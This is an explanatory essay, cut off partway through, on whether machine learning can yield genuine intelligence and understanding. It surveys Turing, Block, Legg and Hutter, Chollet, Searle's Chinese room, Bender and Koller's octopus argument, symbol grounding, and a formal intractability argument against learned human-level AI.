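# Can machine learning produce real intelligence, and why do beliefs about it change so slowly?

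## What does it mean to ask whether a machine is really intelligent?

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems by adjusting a system's internal numbers until its outputs fit data or earn reward, instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of the best-known AI systems of the past decade, including the language models behind chatbots, were built this way. Whether such systems could be intelligent in the way people are, or could only imitate intelligence, is part of an older question about machines in general. Alan Turing took up that question in 1950, and philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed about it ever since. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and how they do it, and partly about the word "intelligent", which they use in at least four ways.

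### How people build a learning system

The older approach was to write rules. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the program looked for keywords in what the user typed and gave a reply that Weizenbaum had attached to the highest-ranked one. He ranked "father" above "everybody", so if a user mentioned a father who feared everybody, the program asked about fathers. Anyone can read rules like these and see why the program answered as it did.

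But people have to know the rules before they can write them down, and nobody knows the rules for most of what people do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher named Friedberg, who saw in 1958 that the choice was either to reduce an activity such as translation to an exact science or to build a machine that can manage without exact instructions.

Machine learning takes the second course. The smallest possible learner has one adjustable number, or weight, *w*, and predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*. Suppose its only example has *x* equal to 2 and *y* equal to 6. The weight starts at 1, so the first prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. The training program squares the error, (*wx* − *y*)², and calculates the slope, which is how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes. The slope is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), here −16, so raising *w* will shrink the error.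 With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the prediction to 4.56. After enough steps *w* settles at 3, a value that no programmer entered.

A neural network is the same idea with many weights, often billions, connected in layers. A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce this error over an enormous quantity of text. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people did not expect this training to produce grammar, working computer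 code and prose in any style.

Developers then usually train the model further by scoring its answers. The scores come from human raters, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, so the weights come to reflect what earned reward as well as what text tends to look like.

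Machine learning produces networks that are hard to understand. The writer Robert Wright, talking to Yascha Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, contrasts them with traditional programs, which people can understand by reading them. A developer can print out every weight of a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

### Four meanings of "intelligent"

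Block takes intelligence in this sense to be something like having thought or reason, as opposed to being cleverer than someone else. The oldest proposal for detecting it in a machine, Turing's imitation game, relies only on behaviour. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, for a fixed time such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence, though a machine that failed might still be intelligent. Chollet thinks that even treating passing as sufficient takes the game too literally, since Turing meant it largely as a device in a philosophical argument.

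An obvious weakness of Turing's test is that the judge can be too easily fooled. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), says that "really dumb chatbots" met Turing's criterion decades ago. That is fair for short, trusting conversations, but less fair to the game as Turing's defenders understand it, because ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to probe it, as Block himself points out.

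Block's own objection is more fundamental. He first strengthened the behavioural definition by dropping the judge and taking intelligence to be the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

Whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the process that produces it. Block illustrates this with a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team with unlimited patience could in principle list all those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine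 picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun.

Nobody could build this machine. Block guesses at 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences to the hour, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what a concept means falls to one conceivable counterexample, whether or not anyone can build it. Against a definition, that works. Against the everyday inference from good conversation to intelligence it is much weaker, because the same number rules out whole-conversation lookup for any real system that can talk freely for an hour. The real system must be doing something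 more economical. (How much more is another matter. Block suggests that a smaller table plus some ELIZA-style tricks might match an ordinary person who is bored and only half listening.)

Block's argument allows for intelligent machines. He expected that anyone who built one would give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he held that its intelligence would then be its own, however much its makers had contributed. He also did not require a machine to work like a brain. He imagined Martians with quite different mental machinery and said that only chauvinism would deny them intelligence. But he could not explain what the right kind of process is. He wrote that the lookup table lacks a certain "richness" and that he wished he could say more.

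Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went back to outward success but widened it enormously. Having examined more than 70 earlier definitions, by the count of *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave this a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

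Here π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person. *E* is the set of environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward is limited. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. If each offers a total reward of 1, an agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one scores 0.0625 on the pair, while an agent that earns the full reward in the complicated one and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001.

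The weighting represents Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, even though Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. A good reasoner tries simple patterns first, and the formula gives agents higher scores for doing so.

The formula places no limits on what happens inside the agent, so a giant table that earned the same rewards as a thinker would get the same score. Block rejects this verdict. The formula also defines intelligence without providing a test for it, because no program can compute *K* exactly. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans, whose brains are largely specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

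Chollet argues that skill at a given task reveals little about how a system would handle something new, because engineers can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited prior knowledge and limited experience into skill, across a range of tasks that require generalisation (success on cases unlike those it learned from). To measure it, he designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. As *PotARCin* (2026) describes them, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Recent systems can solve nearly all of the first set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost, a difference that accuracy scores alone would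 hide. However, the cost of computing is only a rough proxy for how efficiently a system learns from experience, which was Chollet's main concern.

His definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the puzzles may only measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

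### One chess program, four verdicts

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone judging by the moves alone would have had to call its play intelligent. Deep Blue also fits Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, which Chollet quotes, as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. It could not have played the imitation game, because it could not talk, but failing that game does not prove that a machine lacks intelligence. Whether a machine seems intelligent from its behaviour therefore depends on which behaviour we choose to judge.

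Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. His play echoes their intelligence, so it is not evidence of his own. Deep Blue is a harder case because engineers supplied its search method and its ways of valuing a position, but the search found moves that nobody had stored. Even people who accept Block's principle that echoes do not count can disagree about how much of Deep Blue's play was an echo.

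Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low intelligence score because it earns almost no reward in any environment except chess. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past.

Chollet also declines to call a skilled machine intelligent, but for a different reason. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at it is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A program that reaches the same skill in another way gives no such evidence. He says its skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. This is his answer to the charge that critics change the test for intelligence whenever a machine passes it (the "AI effect"). In his view, chess was never a proper test for machines. His answer is consistent, but it commits him to saying in advance what would count as intelligence, and his puzzles are meant to do that.

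If a program learned chess by playing against itself, some of these verdicts would change more than others. A programmer would no longer have devised its strategy, which matters to Block. Legg and Hutter would hardly raise its score if it still played only chess. Chollet's verdict would depend heavily on how many games it needed to learn.

### Consciousness and AGI

None of the four definitions mentions consciousness, or felt experience. A system might solve hard problems and feel nothing, while an animal that can solve few problems might still suffer. Some philosophers hold that genuine thought requires consciousness, but that claim needs its own argument. Writers easily confuse intelligence with consciousness when the debate is heated. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, an essay on a personal blog, moves from whether code can become genuinely intelligent to whether computers will "come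 alive" within two sentences.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a level of ability at which a system is about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Notes from the Circus in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. This definition is stricter because the systems must outperform people and do so autonomously, but looser because it excludes work without a market value. Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

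A person can accept that a system meets a stated definition of AGI and still deny that it is really intelligent, if by "really intelligent" they mean that it works by the right internal process.

### Three kinds of sceptic

Some doubts about machine intelligence are much broader than others. An in-principle sceptic holds that no system built by machine learning can be really intelligent. The blog essay above expresses this view and goes further, since it calls the gaps between "mere code" and intelligence impossible to cross, however the code was produced.

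A method sceptic rules out one method and leaves others open. Hector Zenil, interviewed by Nautilus in June 2026, argues that intelligence about causes requires combining pattern matching with symbolic computation (formal step-by-step logic). He says the systems that recently proved long-standing mathematical results are such hybrids. Their success is therefore not evidence against his view, as it would be if he had ruled out hybrids too.

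A present-systems sceptic claims only that today's systems are not yet intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues mostly take this position. They distinguish capability from intelligence, by which they mean using a few compact ideas, often linked by analogy, to solve many problems. A calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it cannot draw an analogy between one of its functions and another. They say intelligence in this sense is "as of yet" unproven in language models. But they also see little reason to expect it from training aimed at benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and that is a doubt about the method. People do not always stay in one category, so it helps to check which claim someone is making in a given sentence.

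Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, they wrote that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist "by reasonable standards" (reported in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The philosopher Edward Feser replied that they had given no serious definition of intelligence and relied on the Turing test, which cannot distinguish real intelligence from "a mere clever simulation". Like Block, he was asking for evidence about what goes on inside the system.

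In late September 2026, the magazine *Undark* published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, reports in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (2026) that most of them considered machine and human intelligence "fundamentally different". One of these was the linguist Emily Bender, who said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Downes himself thinks the two are fundamentally the same. He found no explanation of what makes them different and suspects that nobody has one.

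An earlier panel of five in The Conversation answered a different question, whether AI will ever reach AGI, meaning that it could tackle any intellectual task a person can. All five said yes. The two panels need not contradict each other, because a machine could do everything a person can do in a fundamentally different way. Five people chosen by an editor are also too few to show what experts in general think. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more radically that the term itself has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers everything from protein models to face matching. If she is right, "Is AI intelligent?" does not refer to any one thing, and the question has to name a system.

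### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the claim is definite, there is a standard way to say how far a piece of evidence should shift someone's belief in it. The probability a person gives the claim beforehand is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, with probabilities written as odds, is then a single multiplication:

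$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a certain language model works out sums instead of recalling them. The model then does well on a new set of sums. The sceptic thinks this result had a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, since the new sums might resemble ones in the training data. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and the new odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. The sceptic still thinks the claim is probably false, but now considers it two and a half times as probable as before.

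Most of the difficulty is in finding evidence that is much more probable if the machine is intelligent than if it isn't. Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The programme discusses Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do mathematics by tapping out answers with his hoof, but was in fact responding to tiny movements of the people watching him. His correct answers were about as probable if he was reading people as if he could calculate, so the ratio of the two probabilities was close to 1, and a thousand more correct answers would have shown very little. The two explanations were separated by having someone who didn't know the answer ask the question, in which case Hans usually got it wrong.

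## Can a system trained on text grasp meaning?

A language model learns mainly from text, which contains words for things such as coconuts and bears but not the things themselves. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that such a model can't understand what it writes, however good its sentences are. On their view it resembles Clever Hans, the horse that gave the right answers to sums without doing any arithmetic. The argument is older than language models, and its most famous version applies to every computer program.

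### The Chinese room

The philosopher Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in reply to people who thought a program could literally understand stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that could process a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story didn't say.

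Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English, which told him what shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that people handed in. Unknown to him, the people outside called the incoming shapes "questions", the outgoing ones "answers" and the rule book "the program". With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, and he would still not understand a word of them. The argument runs as follows:

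1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person could follow all the rules of a program for Chinese and understand no Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing the person lacks that could amount to understanding.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

This conclusion is narrower than "machines can't think". Searle counted brains as machines and left open whether something made of other materials could think too. He held that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that a program does not reproduce them. He therefore doubted in principle that any system could understand just by running a program, whether people wrote its rules or training found them.

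A language model is no exception, because a person could do its multiplications and additions on paper. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) puts the number of weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 at more than 10<sup>11</sup>. A person doing one multiplication per weight, at one per second, would need about 3,000 years to produce a single token.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, he argued, and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders replied that his head would now hold two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle said the Chinese subsystem would know only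 that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. That isn't obvious, since people's brains work out where a thrown ball will land, though few people could do the calculation. But Searle was right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands. Its defenders point to the system's good answers, but the original question was whether good answers are enough to show understanding. Neither side has settled that question, and intuition about a system that takes 3,000 years to produce each token is a poor way to settle it.

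According to the robot reply, symbols alone are not enough, but a computer connected to a camera and limbs could understand them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that this fits theories on which a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between them. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes. His response is a better argument that the robot lacks understanding than that its symbols lack reference, because the symbols now have causal links to things such as hamburgers whether or not he knows about those links. Likewise, a reader can think about hamburgers even though no neuron in the reader's brain knows what they are.

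Other critics asked whether the argument would also deny understanding to a brain, and imagined a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. His reason was that the simulation copies the pattern of the neurons' firings but leaves out their physical effects. This lets him exempt real brains, but he can't say which of their powers matter. Suppose that a tiny worker who knew no Chinese did the job of each neuron in a real Chinese speaker's head. The workers' ignorance wouldn't show whether the speaker understood Chinese. We exempt brains because we already know that people understand things, and the Chinese room gives us no way to find out what else does.

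Searle also relies mostly on how things seem to him inside the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some critics hold that a program could create understanding without consciousness. If they are right, Searle's lack of any sense of understanding is only weak evidence that the program doesn't create it.

### The octopus and the parrot

Forty years later, two linguists made an argument about learning from text in particular. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, call any observable piece of language "form", such as marks on a page or sounds. They take meaning to be a relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for:

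$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents. "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. Their argument has three premises: meaning links form to something outside language, a language model's training data consist only of form, and form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to recover the link. Their conclusion is that a system that learns only by predicting form can't learn meaning.

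They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only reply with the kind of thing B used to say ("Cool idea, great job!"). Finally a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

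The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the octopus example illustrates but does not prove. The paper also cites evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a recording. But television provides pictures along with the words, so these findings suggest that children need interaction, which is a different claim from saying that they need more than form. The findings are also weak evidence about a learner that reads more words than any child will ever hear.

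Bender and Koller's argument is also limited in scope. It covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, which is what they mean by "language model". They say it doesn't apply to systems that also learn from pictures or from tasks that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also consider records of whether a conversation succeeded a promising source of meaning. This makes them method sceptics. Most current chatbots therefore fall at least partly outside their argument, because developers train them on human ratings as well as text, and often on images.

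A brain doesn't touch coconuts either; it receives nerve impulses. If those were mere form, the octopus argument would imply that no one understands anything. Bender and Koller can reply that a child sees and handles a coconut while a parent names it, and so learns the word together with the object. This reply works less well for words that people know only from reading.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender and three colleagues compared a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability. They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves, and called our sense that the text has meaning "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language" (quoted in Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, *Deflating Deflationism*, 2025). In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues call the tendency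 to see meaning in such text "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

People do read meaning into a machine's output, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA. But they also have to do a lot of interpreting when the speaker is human. Bender and Koller give the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon", which the listener has to interpret as putting a hand inside a coat. The listener's need to interpret the words doesn't show that the speaker meant nothing by them. The parrot argument gives us good reason to distrust our impression that a model understands, but we need the octopus argument, or something like it, to show that the impression is false. Freire and colleagues say that not every psychological description of a machine has to be mistaken.

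### Does meaning require contact with things?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's first premise. They argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The clearest case is the word "and", which doesn't refer to any object. Someone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from "A and B", has arguably grasped what "and" means.

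Piantadosi and Hill think many ordinary words are like this. We know that people pay for a postage stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. But a stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be bigger than a house. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so knowing the word can't depend on having seen them all. "Justice" refers to nothing visible, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion even though none exists.

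If this is right, text could teach a good deal of meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered key features of how colours relate (orange, for instance, is nearer to red than to blue). In another they cite, a few examples connecting words to real things were enough to line up a model's whole arrangement of words with the world.

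On this account understanding comes in degrees. People meant something by "water" before they knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O, and learning this enriched the concept. The octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but doesn't know what one looks like. Searle also accepted that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he said the computer's understanding was zero.

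The weakness of the conceptual-role view is that relations alone may not determine what a word refers to. Two sets of things could have the same pattern of relations, and the pattern wouldn't determine which set the words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that words in a public language get their meaning partly from the things they represent, and acknowledges that one could resist its conclusion by rejecting that assumption. Much of this dispute is therefore about what meaning is, which experiments on models can't settle by themselves.

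People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or the mathematician Peano, without having encountered either, because they belong to a community that has a history of using those words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model might inherit reference from that community in much the same way. But a model may have only processed the community's text without belonging to it. A person who has only read about Andromeda has at least seen other lights in the sky, which a model trained only on text has not.

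The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had raised the general problem in 1990, when he asked how symbols could mean something in themselves, without a person to interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition led to more Chinese words and never to a thing. Language models calculate with vectors (lists of numbers), so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and say the central one is reference, which concerns whether an internal state is about something in the world.

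Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models already have internal states that refer to things in the world. Roughly, they think a state can be about a thing if the right causal history connects them, and that training on human feedback can provide such a history. When raters reward accurate answers about Paris, for example, facts about Paris influence the raters, whose ratings help shape the model's weights. This connection is indirect and sometimes bad, since raters also reward confident mistakes, but most people's connection to Peano is indirect too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that the states can refer, not that the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether reference deserves such a central place.

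Cameras and robot bodies have not ended the argument. A vision-language model can learn by judging which captions belong with which images, and it can then find the coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could not do. For Bender and Koller, such training removes the objection in principle, to the extent that the data reflect what people intend. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that seeing and acting are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Searle would agree that they are insufficient, since the man in his imagined robot handled camera data without understanding it.

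### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people argue that a language model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next word. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reply that this argument confuses the training objective with what the system learns in order to meet it. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

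Arithmetic shows how a simple objective can favour a more complicated procedure. Suppose the training text contains many sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million such pairs, so memorising them all would take a lot of capacity. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the 17,999 possible answers would have an error of about 9.8 on each sum, using the logarithmic measure developers normally train with. A model that could add would have an error close to zero. Training therefore favours adding, if the network can find a way to do it.

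This shows that prediction can lead to more than word association, but doesn't show that it has. A model might find a shortcut that works on the training text and fails elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to test the model on new cases or look inside it, and those who have looked inside models have found at least some intermediate steps of reasoning.

Grzankowski and colleagues sort the debunking arguments by how they are supposed to work. Some are meant to show that we don't need understanding to explain a model's behaviour, because training or matrix multiplication already explains it. These arguments succeed only if the two explanations compete and the debunking one is better, and often the explanations are compatible. Thirst and neurons firing can both explain why someone reached for a glass. If being "just matrix multiplication" rules out reasoning in a model, being "just neurons"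 should rule it out in a person, unless the sceptic can explain the difference.

"It predicts the next word" is not clearly a better explanation of what a model writes than "it understands." It fits any output, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will solve. We can use the hypothesis that the model has learned to add, which implies that it will correctly answer sums it has never seen. The argument that prediction makes any further explanation unnecessary is much stronger for reports of feelings. A model that learned from millions of human descriptions of pain would write about pain whether or not it felt any, so its reports are weak evidence that it does.

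Other debunking arguments are meant to rule out understanding altogether, on the grounds that the model has the wrong history or the wrong kind of body. One is the parrot argument, which holds that the text can't reflect any model of the reader's mind because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might learn to represent people's intentions from text, or from feedback training that rewards whatever people prefer. Their reply disputes the sceptic's claim that this is impossible, without proving that it happens. Such arguments also need a premise about what understanding requires, such as a body, and cognitive scientists don't agree on what it requires.

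Another debunking argument starts from failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we stop believing that the student can do arithmetic. This is the most useful of the debunking arguments because it depends on evidence that could have come out the other way. But a failure doesn't always show a lack of understanding. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

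### Checking the octopus's predictions

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Any performance by a machine is therefore equally probable whether he is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A chatbot's mistakes don't support his position either, and anyone who cites them in support of the Chinese room is making a different argument. This doesn't show that he is wrong, but it means that only philosophical argument, or a discovery about which physical processes produce understanding, could change how we judge his claim.

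Bender and Koller took a greater risk of being proved wrong. They claimed that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they gave examples.

Bender and Koller's clearest prediction concerned arithmetic. They asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue "Three plus five equals" and collected five replies. None was correct. Four contained an answer (seven, six, ten and five) and the other had none. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". Keller and Eisenmann report that its successor, GPT-3, could solve written mathematics problems of the kind found in school exams. Some versions of GPT-3 had extra training on following instructions, so the successful one may not have been "pure", but it is hard to see how that training would supply the meaning of "five". The prediction looks wrong. Bender and Koller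 could now say that arithmetic is learnable from form, but they had chosen it because they thought it required connecting language to something outside language.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the plea for help with the bear. It suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store in one reply, and strapping the sticks to one's chest in another. Current chatbots normally answer the same plea with coherent advice. If GPT-2's nonsense was evidence for Bender and Koller's view, sensible answers are evidence against it, though fairly weak evidence, since chatbots have had feedback training and the internet is full of advice about bears. Bender and Koller do not accept that more text could help, because they already let the octopus listen for as long as it likes. The catapult is a worse test, because a system without hands can't build one even if it understands the instructions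 perfectly, just as an engineer who has lost the use of her hands can't.

Two other predictions remain largely untested in their strict form. The first was that a model trained only on Java code, with no examples of what the programs do, could not work out a program's output. Real code collections do include such examples, in tests that check, for instance, that a function given 3 and 5 returns 8. Bender and Koller say that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. That seems mistaken, because a language model learns to predict the 8 like any other token. The second prediction was that a system trained on text and on separate, unlabelled photos could not answer questions about a photo. Ordinary vision-language models don't test this, because they learn from images paired with text. But the finding that a few examples can connect a text model's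 words to the world suggests that whatever the model is missing may be small.

Translation is the most awkward case for Bender and Koller. They discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That could be true, but a sceptic who answered every success this way would hold a position like Searle's, which no performance could count against.

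## Has anyone proved that learning systems cannot reach human intelligence?

Searle, Bender and Koller all rely on a view of what understanding is, so anyone with a different view can reject their conclusions. A mathematical proof would be harder to reject. If it were sound and its assumptions fitted real machines and people, no later success by a machine could overturn it. Several researchers claim to have such a proof, or something close to one.

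People who argue that learning systems cannot reach human intelligence mean different things by "cannot". The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments by the kind of limit involved. It might be that no computer program could do what people do, or that none could do it in a reasonable time. A language model might be too simple a device, whatever its weights. Or the right weights might exist, but no feasible amount of data would lead training to them. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments depend on whether training can find the right weights.

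Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. But these theorems only guarantee that suitable weights exist. Landgrebe and Smith, who consider AGI mathematically impossible, rightly point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that training might never find them.

### The proof that learning is intractable

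*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), makes the most formal claim. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle, but they deny that anyone could build such a machine in practice by training it on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. Her examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves like people. The standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might show 10 of them in a given situation. A program that chose at random would do something human-like 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a modest chance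 of finding a program that does slightly better:

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and *B* is the set of all behaviours. The situations come from 𝒟, the source of the examples, and each takes *n* bits to describe. The margin over chance, ε(*n*), may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

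Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is intractable, which means that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to run a method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> (a million) steps, but about 40 trillion years to run one that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

The proof borrows a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance and works by contradiction:

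1. The puzzle supplies examples, each consisting of a string of bits and one further bit. It comes with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the further bits as behaviours.
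4. If the resulting program beat chance on new examples, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed to beat chance, there would almost certainly be none.
5. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so there can be no such method.

The puzzle is hard, even though its two possible answers are so different, because a short program can produce output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program, which is what encryption relies on.

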